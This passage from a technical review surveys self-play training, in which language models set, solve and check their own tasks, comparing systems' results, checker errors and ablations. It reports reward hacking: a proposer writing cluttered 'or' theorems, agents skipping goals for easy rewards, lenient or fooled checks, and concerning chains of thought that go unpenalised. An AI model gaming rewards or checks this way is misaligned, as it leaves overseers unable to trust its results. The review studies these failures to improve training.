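*Dreaming in Code* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully) also has a language model set the goals and the game engine determine whether the agent achieves them. It uses Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through a series of underground floors. Earlier curricula for Craftax could only vary the random seed that determines the terrain. The paper's system, DiCode, uses an open language model, Qwen3-235B, to write a Python program for each level. The program can give the player equipment, place creatures and materials, and change rules such as how much damage monsters do. It also sets the goal by listing some of the game's built-in achievements. The game engine records which achievements the agent earns, and a standard function compares them with the list.

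DiCode builds each new level from a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants it solves less than a quarter of the time. Among eligible parents, it favours those with high learnability. Qwen3-235B receives the parent's description and the agent's success rates, describes a new variant in words, and then turns the description into code. About 60% of the programs pass a short trial run, which rejects those that crash. The trial does not test whether the agent can reach the goal, so an impossible level can enter training. DiCode seldom selects such a level again because its success rate and learnability are zero.

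The agent also tended to ignore the level's goal and take the easy rewards that Craftax gives for simple things such as eating or collecting wood. This made the success rate a misleading signal for the language model, because a level that the agent ignores has the same low success rate as one that is too hard. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's average return in the ordinary game. They also withheld the reward for any achievement that the starting state already satisfied.

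After 2 billion steps of training, DiCode's agents had a mean return of 48.6 on 1,024 unseen worlds from the ordinary game. The best alternative, ordinary training with no curriculum, reached 41.6. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which the other methods practically never did. However, the methods had the same number of training steps, not the same amount of computing. On matched hardware, DiCode took about 32 hours and ordinary training about 9, and DiCode also had to run a large language model.

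| Version of DiCode | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.6 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.4 |
| Smaller language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.4 |
| Language model sets goals but cannot change the world | 42.8 |
| Language model sees neither the parent level nor the agent's results | 41.1 |
| Ordinary training, no curriculum | 41.6 |

Levels that the language model wrote without any information about the agent were no better than the ordinary game. Most of the benefit therefore depended on feedback from the engine's results, though the version without feedback also removed the parent level, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Choosing parent levels at random lowered the mean return only slightly, but it cut the success rate against gnome warriors from 14.7% to 0.6%.

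Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that selecting levels by learnability could keep levels decided by chance in the curriculum, as in the coin-toss game. Skill mostly decides the outcome in their own game, but they suggest adding a measure of learning progress.

### Tasks that come with their own checking code

Most practical tasks have no game engine to record success. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes both the task and the code that checks it. As the challenger, the model (Meta's Llama-3.1-8B) tries out the tools of an environment, such as the order database of an online shop, and then writes an instruction, a checking function, an example solution and three failure cases. A program runs the code and keeps the task only if the example solution passes and all the failure cases fail. The same model then attempts these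 tasks and trains on the attempts that pass.

The example solution is meant to prove that the task is possible, like Alice's demonstration in asymmetric self-play. But here the proof is only as reliable as the function that checks the solution, which the challenger also wrote.

To see how much each part of the filter contributed, one researcher read 50 attempts at shop tasks for each version. When the filter required only an instruction and a checking function that ran, 47.7% of tasks survived, and many were impossible, such as returning an order that did not exist. Also requiring the example solution to pass cut the survival rate to 9.5% and removed many impossible tasks, but more wrong attempts passed. Some checking functions were so lenient that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

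To see how a sensible filter can have this effect, suppose that 50 of 1,000 checking functions accept everything, the other 950 are exact, and the challenger's example solution is right one time in 20. All 50 lenient functions survive, but only about 48 of the exact ones do, so the lenient share rises from 5% to just over half. Requiring the functions to reject the failure cases then removes the lenient ones. In the experiment, this step reduced the survival rate to 5.2%, and the researcher found no more wrong attempts that passed.

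This is one of the few direct comparisons between generated checks and human judgement, but it is small. Finding no wrongly passed attempts among 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Any such errors would also be concentrated among the attempts that pass, the only ones used for training. Many attempts that were correct or faced a hopeless task still received a zero, mostly because the instruction left something out, such as which of several orders to return. This training method ignores attempts with a reward of zero, so these errors waste effort but don't teach the model to avoid good behaviour. GRPO would penalise the actions in a wrongly failed attempt whenever other attempts in its group passed.

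Zhou and colleagues measured the gains on existing benchmarks that have their own checks. They compared their method with PAE, an earlier system in which the same model proposes tasks from the documentation and then judges its own attempts.

| Test environment | Before training | PAE | Self-Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
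| Online shop | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average nearly doubles, but web browsing accounts for over 60% of the gain. PAE is also an imperfect test of what happens without the checking code, because its proposer does not explore the environment before writing tasks. A second experiment helps separate the effects of these two differences. The larger Llama-3.1-70B attempted the tasks and the smaller model imitated every attempt, including failures, so the training needed no judge. The smaller model then averaged 30.1% with PAE's tasks and 32.2% with the Self-Challenging tasks, a gap of about 2 percentage points, compared with nearly 11 when it had to learn from its own attempts. The checks and filters therefore seem to matter most when a learner has to tell its own successes from its failures, although impossible tasks may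 also do more harm in that setting.

When there were few self-written tasks, success on them was a poor guide to outside performance. In the calculation environment, more attempts per task always raised the score on the training tasks, so that score alone could not show whether performance on the benchmark was improving. The benchmark score fell slightly with 200 tasks, barely rose with 400, and improved steadily only with 800.

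### Checks that reject good solutions

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 222 tasks from existing benchmarks and asked them to write a program to check solutions to each task. The models saw what a solver would see, without the reference solution. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases, including alternative correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

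Every model's generated checks were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, with rejection rates of 79% to 96% and acceptance rates of 21% to 70%. The main score is J from the theory of noisy judges, which is the share of valid solutions accepted minus the share of invalid ones accepted, averaged over tasks and multiplied by 100. The best model in the common setup, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.

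J averages 0.62, which would be good enough for training if it held on every task, but it does not. In four further batches of checks from GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs rejected everything, and these programs caused at least 93% of wrong rejections. GRPO would get no training signal from tasks with such programs.

The individual mistakes are often mundane. On one banking task, the program's list of permitted operations left out a harmless database query, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. On a shopping task, the program had to find three office items, but its keyword list did not include headphones.

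The models had tested their programs, but the tests often missed the same cases as the programs. One model wrote a check for fixes to Django, a software framework for websites. The check wrongly ruled out changes to certain files, but the model tested it only with a fix in a different file. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. They examined 16 faulty programs in detail. In eight, the self-tests used only solutions that the mistaken condition allowed. In the other eight, the model never got any correct solution to pass and submitted the program anyway. The researchers chose these programs because they had failed, so the even split doesn't show how common each fault is.

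The filter in Self-Challenging Agents requires the example solution to pass, so it would catch a program that rejects everything but not one that accepts the example and rejects other valid solutions. The learner would then be rewarded only for approaches that the challenger anticipated. Similarly, the failure cases test only the mistakes that the challenger anticipated.

More reasoning did not reliably help. On tool-calling tasks, a higher reasoning setting led GPT-6 Astra's programs to accept 63 more valid cases, but also 128 more invalid ones. Changing the software around the model had a larger effect. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 54 in the common setup to 66 in Anthropic's own coding tool, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 53 to 26 in OpenAI's. Each configuration ran only once per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

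The generated programs accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of the deliberate attacks, depending on the model. Those attacks came from a fixed list, and a learner in training could find others, so these rates do not predict how well the checks would work over a long training run. Yin and colleagues did not train any model on the generated checks.

Human-written checks can also be wrong. Before the experiment, the researchers excluded 45 of their original 267 tasks because the benchmarks' checks or answer keys were faulty. In 35 cases, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

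### Scoring recordings of play

Commercial video games seldom give outside programs access to their internal state, and many goals in them are hard to express in code. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used a language model to judge success from video. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a version of Gemini, Google's family of language models. It sees the screen and controls the game with a keyboard and mouse. During self-improvement, one Gemini model sets tasks that seem achievable from the current situation, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores a recording of each attempt from 0 to 100. The score reflects whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions, and 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored recordings.

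The team adjusted the scoring instructions to match people's preferences between pairs of recordings in a small dataset. The paper does not report how often the final scores agreed with people, test the judge on recordings from the improved agent, or compare the results with training that uses a different judge.

The first experiment used a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the team had left out of SIMA 2's earlier training. At first, SIMA 2 succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them and averaged higher than experienced human players. But these scores came from the same Gemini judge that had guided the training, so they may reflect better play, fewer wasted movements, or habits that this judge overrates. Elsewhere in the paper, the team checks ASKA tasks with programs that read the text on the screen,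 so it could have measured performance on at least some tasks without relying on the judge.

In the second experiment, the task setter chose what to practise and used the judge's scores to concentrate on weak skills, such as using the game's crafting menu. People then guided the trained agent through the stages of building a settlement, so it did not have to plan them itself. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence of improvement, because a finished shelter does not depend on Gemini's score.

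The third experiment took place in worlds generated by Genie 3, a neural network that produces video in response to the agent's actions. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes and improved on nearly all of its training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural scenes. Improvement in new scenes makes it less likely that the agent merely memorised places, but it could still have learned to get high scores from the judge without completing the tasks. The generated worlds have no underlying game state that could be used to check the judge's scores.

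### When one family of models writes, solves and scores

The systems differ most in how many of the roles they give to related models.

| System | Sets the tasks | Attempts the tasks | Decides success in training or practice | Decides success in the main outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Minecraft |
| Eureka | Benchmark designers | Small control network | Reward code from GPT-4, selected by the benchmark's measure | The same measure |
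| DiCode | Qwen3-235B | Small control network | Craftax | Craftax |
| Self-Challenging Agents | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Code from Llama-3.1-8B | The benchmarks' checks |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini, or progress in the game |

Related models may misinterpret a task in the same way. If the model that writes an instruction treats "exchange" as "return", the solver may return the item and the checking code may pass it, and nothing inside the loop would reveal the error. How often this happens is unknown. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor the SIMA Team replaced only the judge with a model from another family, which would show how much of the measured success depends on shared mistakes. Such a judge could still share some of them, since different companies train their models on much of the same text.

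It is also unclear whether the checks would still work in longer training. In the main Self-Challenging experiment, the challenger stayed fixed and the solver learned from a single batch of 12,000 attempts, which gave it little opportunity to find and exploit loopholes. SIMA 2 trained for several rounds, but there is no published measure of whether its judge became less accurate as the agent's behaviour changed. To find out, researchers would have to compare the judge's scores with human judgments or the game's own record throughout training, especially for the highest-scoring attempts.

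## Experiments in which a language model sets problems and a program checks the answers

In several of the systems above, a language model wrote both a task and the code that marked it, so one misunderstanding could spoil both. In programming and formal mathematics, separate tools can check the answers. An interpreter runs a program and shows what it does, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The learner can't change either tool, so it can invent its own problems and still receive trustworthy marks, though the problems may not be worth solving.

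### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on coding exercises that the models wrote themselves. One network acts as both proposer and solver, with different instructions for each role. Each exercise has a program, an input and the resulting output, and each of the three task types hides a different one of these.

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks the answer |
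|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | Compares it with the true output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input | Runs the program on it and compares the outputs |
| Induction | Half of a set of input-output pairs, and a short description | A program | Runs it and compares the outputs, including those for the hidden pairs |

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input. Python computes the output, so the answer key doesn't come from the model. A proposal fails if the program crashes, returns nothing or uses certain packages that could damage the system. It also fails if a second run gives a different output, because such a task has no single right answer. This check is weak, since a program that returned one of two values at random would pass half the time unless the package filter had already caught it. For induction, the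 proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description. Python computes the outputs, but nothing checks the description, so a wrong one could mislead the solver.

The solver's attempts then determine the proposer's reward. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

This formula seems to favour tasks that the solver almost never completes, but chance softens it. With n attempts at a task whose true success rate is p, the average reward is

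(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n,

because all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the proposer then gets nothing instead of 1. For two attempts this equals p(1 − p), the learnability. For eight attempts the average reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time, and for 64 attempts at about 6%. Measuring success more carefully therefore pushes the proposer towards harder tasks.

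Suppose the proposer writes a program that adds up the even numbers in a list and subtracts 1 for each odd number. The proposer also chooses the input [3, 8, 5, 10, 2]. Python runs the program twice, gets 18 both times and accepts the task. As a deduction exercise, the solver has to predict 18. If two of eight attempts are right, each correct attempt earns a reward of 1, each wrong one earns −0.5 (or −1 if the format is also wrong), and the proposer earns 0.75. If seven of eight attempts succeed after more training, the same task earns the proposer only 0.125. As an abduction exercise, the solver sees the program and the number 18 and has to give any list that produces 18. The list [18] works, so a solver that learns to give this answer will always succeed and the proposer will earn nothing.

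Valid exercises go into a store whether or not they earn a reward. The proposer sees a few of them before writing the next one and is told to write something different. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, as the first entry.

### What the exercises taught

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on human-written coding and mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average scores before and after training.

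| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The 7B Coder model averaged 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best comparable model that had practised on problems collected by people. This margin is small, given that the models started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B and some tests were short. For example, AIME is a competition with 30 problems a year, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

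The larger gains in mathematics are surprising because the training consisted entirely of coding exercises. They may be due in large part to mathematics that Qwen had already learned from human text. Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, as the theory section noted, and Llama gained much less. Llama also gained more from an existing method that used human-written problems (4.5 points overall) than from Absolute Zero (3.2 points). The results show that self-set exercises can be useful practice, but they are weaker evidence that these exercises can replace human-written ones across models.

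The Llama model also occasionally produced what Zhao and colleagues call "concerning chains of thought". They named this the "uh-oh moment" and called for safety-aware training. Python checks only the final answer, so hostile or deceptive reasoning doesn't lower the model's reward if the answer is right and the format is correct.

### Conjectures for a theorem prover

Lean is a language for formal mathematics in which theorems are stated precisely enough for software to check their proofs. Models are usually trained to write these proofs by expert iteration, in which the model attempts many proofs and then trains on the ones the checker accepts. Progress slows once only hard statements remain. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) report that at one point in training, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements were correct.

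The Self-play Theorem Prover adds a proposer, which takes a theorem that the system has already proved and a lemma (a smaller result) from the proof, and writes a related conjecture. The solver tries to prove both these conjectures and the unproved statements in a fixed dataset. The proposer then trains on conjectures that the solver proves in at most a quarter of its attempts, provided that the proof uses the lemma.

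In addition to selecting for difficulty, the program filters out the 20% of remaining conjectures whose proofs are shortest relative to the length of the statement. This discourages long statements that are hard only because they are cluttered. The program also gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements in the dataset. Without this weighting, the proposer could end up producing only one kind of theorem, one that reliably earns a reward.

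At least 47% of the conjectures were provable, so the solver had far more successes to learn from. In Lean, the system proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook during training, compared with 13.2% for the previous best result. The solver trained on these statements, so the figure isn't a score on an unseen test. But the proofs are still correct, and the model couldn't have memorised them from the dataset, which contained no solutions. Dong and Ma also took copies of a model at several points during self-play in Isabelle, another proof language, and continued training them with expert iteration alone. Self-play made faster progress than expert iteration from each starting point.

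### When a proposer learns to write clutter

The filters in STP addressed a problem that gets worse in longer runs. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on 3,323 fixed target problems. The main run generated more than 6 billion tokens. For each unsolved target, a proposer wrote a simpler related problem. One version rewarded the proposer only for difficulty. The reward was zero if the solver always failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30% of the batch, and 1 − s otherwise.

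After about 4 million attempts, this proposer began to write long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". The share of such conclusions rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% in the targets, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove many of these problems, which gave it more training material than before, but it solved fewer targets than with the full method.

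The proposer could raise its reward by joining statements with "or". Suppose that the solver always proves a simple statement A, which earns the proposer nothing. If the proposer joins A to nine unrelated false statements, the result is still true, since an "or" statement needs only one true part. But if the solver picks a part at random and tries to prove it, its success rate drops to 10% and the reward rises to 0.9. The mathematics is no deeper than before, and the solver has mainly learned to search through irrelevant statements. This is reward hacking by the proposer. Lean's verdicts are all correct, and the fault lies in using difficulty to measure what a problem teaches.

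Theorists have started to study the same problem. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network and the proposer as taking random steps between neighbours. They show that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the network is well connected, given certain assumptions about the trained prover and about what information the proposer has about the network. But the additional theorems aren't necessarily useful, and Chen and Li say they added a measure of diversity to guide the proposer because of the drift towards artificial complexity.

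### A guide for the proposer

Bailey and colleagues' full method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, the guide. All three roles start from the same model, but the guide doesn't change during self-play. It rates each invented problem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has redundant assumptions (0 or 1). A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the score zero. Otherwise the score is

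relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of zero. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty.

Suppose the solver proves each of two invented problems in one of eight attempts, so both earn 0.875 for difficulty. One is a lemma with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 0 and no redundant assumptions, so its guide score is 7 and its reward is about 6.1. The other is just as relevant but contains a confusing mix of unrelated alternatives, so its complexity is 3 and its reward is zero.

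With the guide, the invented problems stayed close to the targets in length and in their use of "or". That alone is weak evidence that the model has good taste in mathematics, because the researchers had watched a long test run, noted the flaws in the problems and written a rubric to penalise them, which explicitly mentions "or" clauses. They had also trained the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, mainly so that it would follow the required format, and it may have picked up some of that model's judgement. Whether the guided problems helped the solver with its targets matters more.

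### What the ablations isolate

Bailey and colleagues compared the full method with versions that left out parts of it and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The table lists them from best to worst.

| Version | Writes each problem for an unsolved target | Uses the guide | Trains the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No guide | Yes | No | Yes |
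| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No |
| No targets | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | No invented problems | No | No proposer |

The last two rows were about equal. Without targets, the proposer wrote many hard but solvable problems, and Lean checked every proof, yet the solver did not improve on the problems people had chosen. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that checking answers correctly is not enough to make a curriculum useful.

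The two versions that train the proposer without a guide differ mainly in whether the proposer is shown a target. Showing it one took the method from no benefit to most of the total benefit, even though the proposer later began to write cluttered problems. The frozen proposer could not drift in this way, but its problems stopped being useful as the solver mastered them. Training the proposer was therefore worthwhile despite the reward hacking.

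The guide's own contribution is less certain. To estimate where each run was heading, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved at least once:

R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the number of attempts so far, R_0 is the initial share, and A is the level at which the curve flattens out. C_mid sets the curve's midpoint and B its steepness. The estimated final level was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. When the researchers refitted the main run's curve to random halves of its data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.1%. If the other run's estimate is equally uncertain, the gap of 1.6 points is about one standard error. The version with the guide was ahead throughout training, but successive points in one run are not independent evidence. The full method's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, about 7%, is much less likely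 to be due to this kind of error, although refitting one run doesn't measure how much a second run would differ.

The full method also solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Part of that gap arises because the researchers selected problems that one ordinary run had missed, so that run necessarily scored zero. They also gave the full method 8 million attempts, compared with 4 million for ordinary reinforcement learning. In another comparison, the small trained model overtook a prover with 671 billion parameters, but the large model had four attempts at each problem, while the small one had eight in each of about 200 rounds.

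Self-play can also stall because of the solver. When Bailey and colleagues switched to CISPO, a training method related to GRPO, the solver soon gave almost identical answers each time it attempted a problem. It then solved most problems either always or never, which left the proposer with almost no reward to learn from. With CISPO, self-play was no better than training on the targets alone.

### Paying for progress

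Difficulty is a stand-in for what a problem will teach. A more direct approach is to let a copy of the solver practise on the problem and measure what it has learned. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, do this in a system called SOAR. They collected competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes sets of 64 questions with answers. For each set, another copy trains for ten steps and then takes a test of 64 real hard problems with known answers. The proposer's reward is

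accuracy after practice − accuracy before practice.

The solver then returns to its earlier state, so that the next set is tested from the same starting point. When the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, the program keeps the best improved solver and measures further progress from there. The proposer never sees the hard problems and learns which questions help only from the change in test scores.

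SOAR applies its verifier only to the real problems, so no program checks the practice questions or their answers. It therefore separates correct marking during practice from progress on problems that people care about, whereas Absolute Zero and STP combine them.

Solvers trained only on hard problems solved 9.6% of unseen hard problems from the MATH benchmark at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the questions that had led to progress in SOAR raised this by 9.3 percentage points, while giving the ordinary method four times as many attempts per problem raised it by only 2.8. On HARP, another set of competition problems, SOAR's questions added 4.2 points. They also helped on a third benchmark that had not been used to select them. Even with the SOAR questions, a single attempt at a hard MATH problem succeeded only about 2% of the time.

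Sundaram and colleagues also tested proposers rewarded for setting moderately difficult questions instead of for the solver's progress. Solvers trained on these questions did worse on average, and their results varied widely between runs. Questions from one of the three difficulty-rewarded proposers led to little or no progress on any benchmark. The questions from these proposers had also become repetitive. They scored 10.8 on an estimate of the number of distinct ideas in a set, compared with 34.9 for the untrained model and 32.0 and 34.7 for proposers rewarded for progress on MATH and HARP. Three runs are too few to show how often a reward for difficulty fails, but the loss of variety may explain the failure.

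However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, found fully correct solutions in 55% of the difficulty-trained proposers' problems, compared with 32.8% of the SOAR problems that had led to progress. About 63% of the SOAR problems were at least well-posed. Wrong answers therefore did less harm than a narrow set of questions. But practice was brief, and in the final tests the solver also trained on real problems with correct answers. Long training on wrong answers alone could have very different results.

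The version without targets in Bailey and colleagues' study produced no benefit even though its marking was correct, while SOAR produced a benefit despite many wrong answers. Correct marking of practice problems is therefore not sufficient for a good curriculum and, at least for short practice, not strictly necessary. In both studies, the benefit depended on some connection to real problems whose answers could be checked reliably.

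Rewarding progress takes a lot of compute because each set of questions requires training several solvers. Sundaram and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method. The reward is also coarse. One extra success on a test of 64 problems changes the accuracy by 1.6 points, which is more than the average improvement needed to keep a new solver. The program therefore has to average over several solvers to separate progress from luck. Rewarding difficulty requires only the attempts that the solver makes anyway, which is why most systems do it. Proposers seem to have much of the useful knowledge before training. Some question sets from the untrained model worked as well as SOAR's, and training mainly made the proposer produce good sets more reliably. The trained proposer was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself.

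### What counts as learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a general explanation for why self-play stops improving. They argue that a loop can keep producing data without producing anything more for the learner to absorb. Their definition starts from compression. Among all models P that fit within a given size and amount of computation, find the one that minimises

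|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the model's description, and the second term is the average length of the extra description needed for what the model fails to predict in the data X. For the best model, the first term measures the learnable structure in the data, and the second measures what looks like noise to a learner with those limits.

Copying exercises score low on both structure and noise, because a tiny rule predicts every answer. Exercises with random answers score low on structure and high on noise, because no rule helps predict them. Long multiplication scores higher on structure, because predicting the answers requires more substantial rules. The measure therefore handles the coin-toss game correctly, whereas learnability does not.

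What counts as structure depends on the learner. A proposer can multiply two primes and ask for the factors, so it knows the answer without having to solve the problem. A solver can learn to find the factors when the primes are small, but when they have hundreds of digits, the answers look random to any learner with realistic limits. Liu and colleagues regard this gap between asking and answering as the source of progress in self-play, provided that the gap grows with the solver's ability. They recommend updating the proposer and judge as the solver improves, increasing the model's capacity, and bringing in outside information such as new documents.

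They also attribute the early plateaus of existing systems to a lack of learnable information. Their examples include trivial, copy-like tasks in Absolute Zero and the later decline of R-Zero (see "Experiments in which a language model supplies its own reward"). The proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver always completes, but copy-like tasks may appear partly because they still enter the store of examples and because the first example was itself a copying program.

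The definition has two weaknesses as a guide to choosing tasks. Nobody can search all possible models for the best one, so a working system needs an approximation. The definition also does not measure relevance. A long series of cluttered "or" theorems contains plenty of structure, including rules for finding the one part that matters, but a solver could learn all of it without getting better at the problems people chose. A loop can therefore satisfy Liu and colleagues' condition and still fail the test that Bailey and colleagues used.

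### A faulty checker distorts the choice of tasks

Ordinary software tests are less reliable than the almost perfect checkers used so far. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) warns that a solver can exploit an imperfect verifier, corrupting its own training and any curriculum based on its success rate. Its system instead uses formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets a written specification.

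Errors in judging answers do more damage when the learner chooses its tasks than when the tasks are fixed. The judge from the earlier sections passes every right answer and one wrong answer in five. On a fixed task, this only reduces the expected update by a fifth, but when the learner chooses its tasks, it also makes impossible tasks look learnable. The table shows the effect on Absolute Zero's reward, with eight attempts per task.

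| Solver's true success rate | Proposer's average reward, perfect checker | Proposer's average reward, faulty checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (impossible task) | 0 | 0.63 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The proposer would move towards impossible tasks, and the solver would then train mostly on wrong answers that passed by luck. An error rate that is tolerable on a fixed set of problems can therefore ruin a self-chosen curriculum.

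The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors may not be, as the sorting program in the first section showed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier noise, cites separate studies of correct answers that were rejected, test suites that pass incorrect programs, and whether errors are independent within a group of attempts.

Even proof checkers can reject correct proofs in practice. Bailey and colleagues stopped Lean after 200 seconds per proof, so a correct proof that took longer to check would count as a failure. This can make a problem look harder than it is. Accepting a false proof would be more dangerous here, because it can lead to rewards for setting impossible problems, but a time limit cannot cause that error.

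### How far the results reach

Code and formal mathematics are unusually convenient because the proposer only has to write the problem. Bailey and colleagues point out that for a robot, the proposer would also have to supply an environment and a rule for judging success. Language models often got these parts wrong in the previous section. Yang and colleagues add that creative writing, open-ended questions and long interactions can have several good outcomes, whose quality may depend on context or later consequences. A program that compares an answer with a key can't judge such outcomes.

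The strongest evidence of transfer is Absolute Zero's improvement in mathematics after training on coding exercises. But both fields depend on exact, step-by-step reasoning and have exact answers, so this doesn't show that the same practice would improve medical advice or the choice of a research question.

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement matches the original problem, so formal mathematics still depends on human judgement for that. Bailey and colleagues' targets were mostly machine translations of ordinary problems into Lean, and some translations were wrong. The researchers removed a statement if a model could prove its opposite, then asked GPT-5 mini to identify others that looked impossible. Neither step would catch a translation that is provable but means something different from the original problem. Lean would accept a proof of it, and the system would count a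 success even though the original problem had not been solved.

SOAR might work in fields where practice tasks are hard to mark, because it needs trustworthy answers only for the real test problems. A hospital, for example, might have a few hundred past cases with confirmed diagnoses but no way of checking invented ones. So far Sundaram and colleagues have tried the method only in mathematics and one small model. If the test set is small or unrepresentative, the proposer will learn to improve performance on those cases.

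Bailey and colleagues are optimistic that self-play could work with imperfect verification, since people learn from problems they set themselves and can't always check, but their experiments don't test this. Their findings about the proposer are more likely to apply elsewhere, because the clutter in its problems came from rewarding the proposer for difficulty and had little to do with Lean. In formal mathematics, the researchers could spot the clutter by counting "or" clauses and then measure how much it hurt results on a fixed set of targets. A proposer that wrote needlessly confusing legal or medical cases would be harder to catch, since a confusing case may also be a realistic one.

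## Experiments in which a language model supplies its own reward

Each system in the previous section checked at least some answers with a tool or an answer key. The experiments in this section train language models without using correct answers, and base rewards on how much a model's answers agree with each other or how confident the model is. This often raises scores on outside tests, sometimes by as much as training with correct answers does, but longer runs often end in collapse.

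### Majority voting on the test questions

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains models on a test's questions without showing them the answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most frequent answer serves as the label for the majority-vote reward. GRPO trains the model on 32 of these attempts. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each of four benchmarks: the mathematics competitions AIME 2024 and AMC, MATH-500, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were right before and after training.

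| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains are large in mathematics and small in science. Because the models were trained on these same questions, the table doesn't show how they would do on new ones. Zuo and colleagues therefore also tested copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on benchmarks that weren't used to train those copies, and those scores rose too.

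A model that learns from its own votes can become more accurate than those votes, as He and colleagues show. Before training, the most frequent of 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, and after training a single answer was right 68.1% of the time. (They label these figures AIME 2024, but the trained score is the one that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, and the starting scores also fit AMC.) The model can surpass its original votes because it votes again at every step, and practice on some questions can correct its votes on others, as Wilson and colleagues also found.

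Zuo and colleagues also point to "lucky hits", rewards that are correct even though the label is wrong. Suppose 16 attempts at a question give the right answer twice, one wrong answer five times and nine other wrong answers once each. The vote picks the wrong label, but the nine other wrong answers still correctly receive zero, so 9 of the 16 rewards are correct. This count overstates how useful the vote is. The vote rewards none of the right answers and 5 of the 14 wrong ones, which gives a J of −0.36, so the update on this question still points the wrong way.

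### Confidence as a reward

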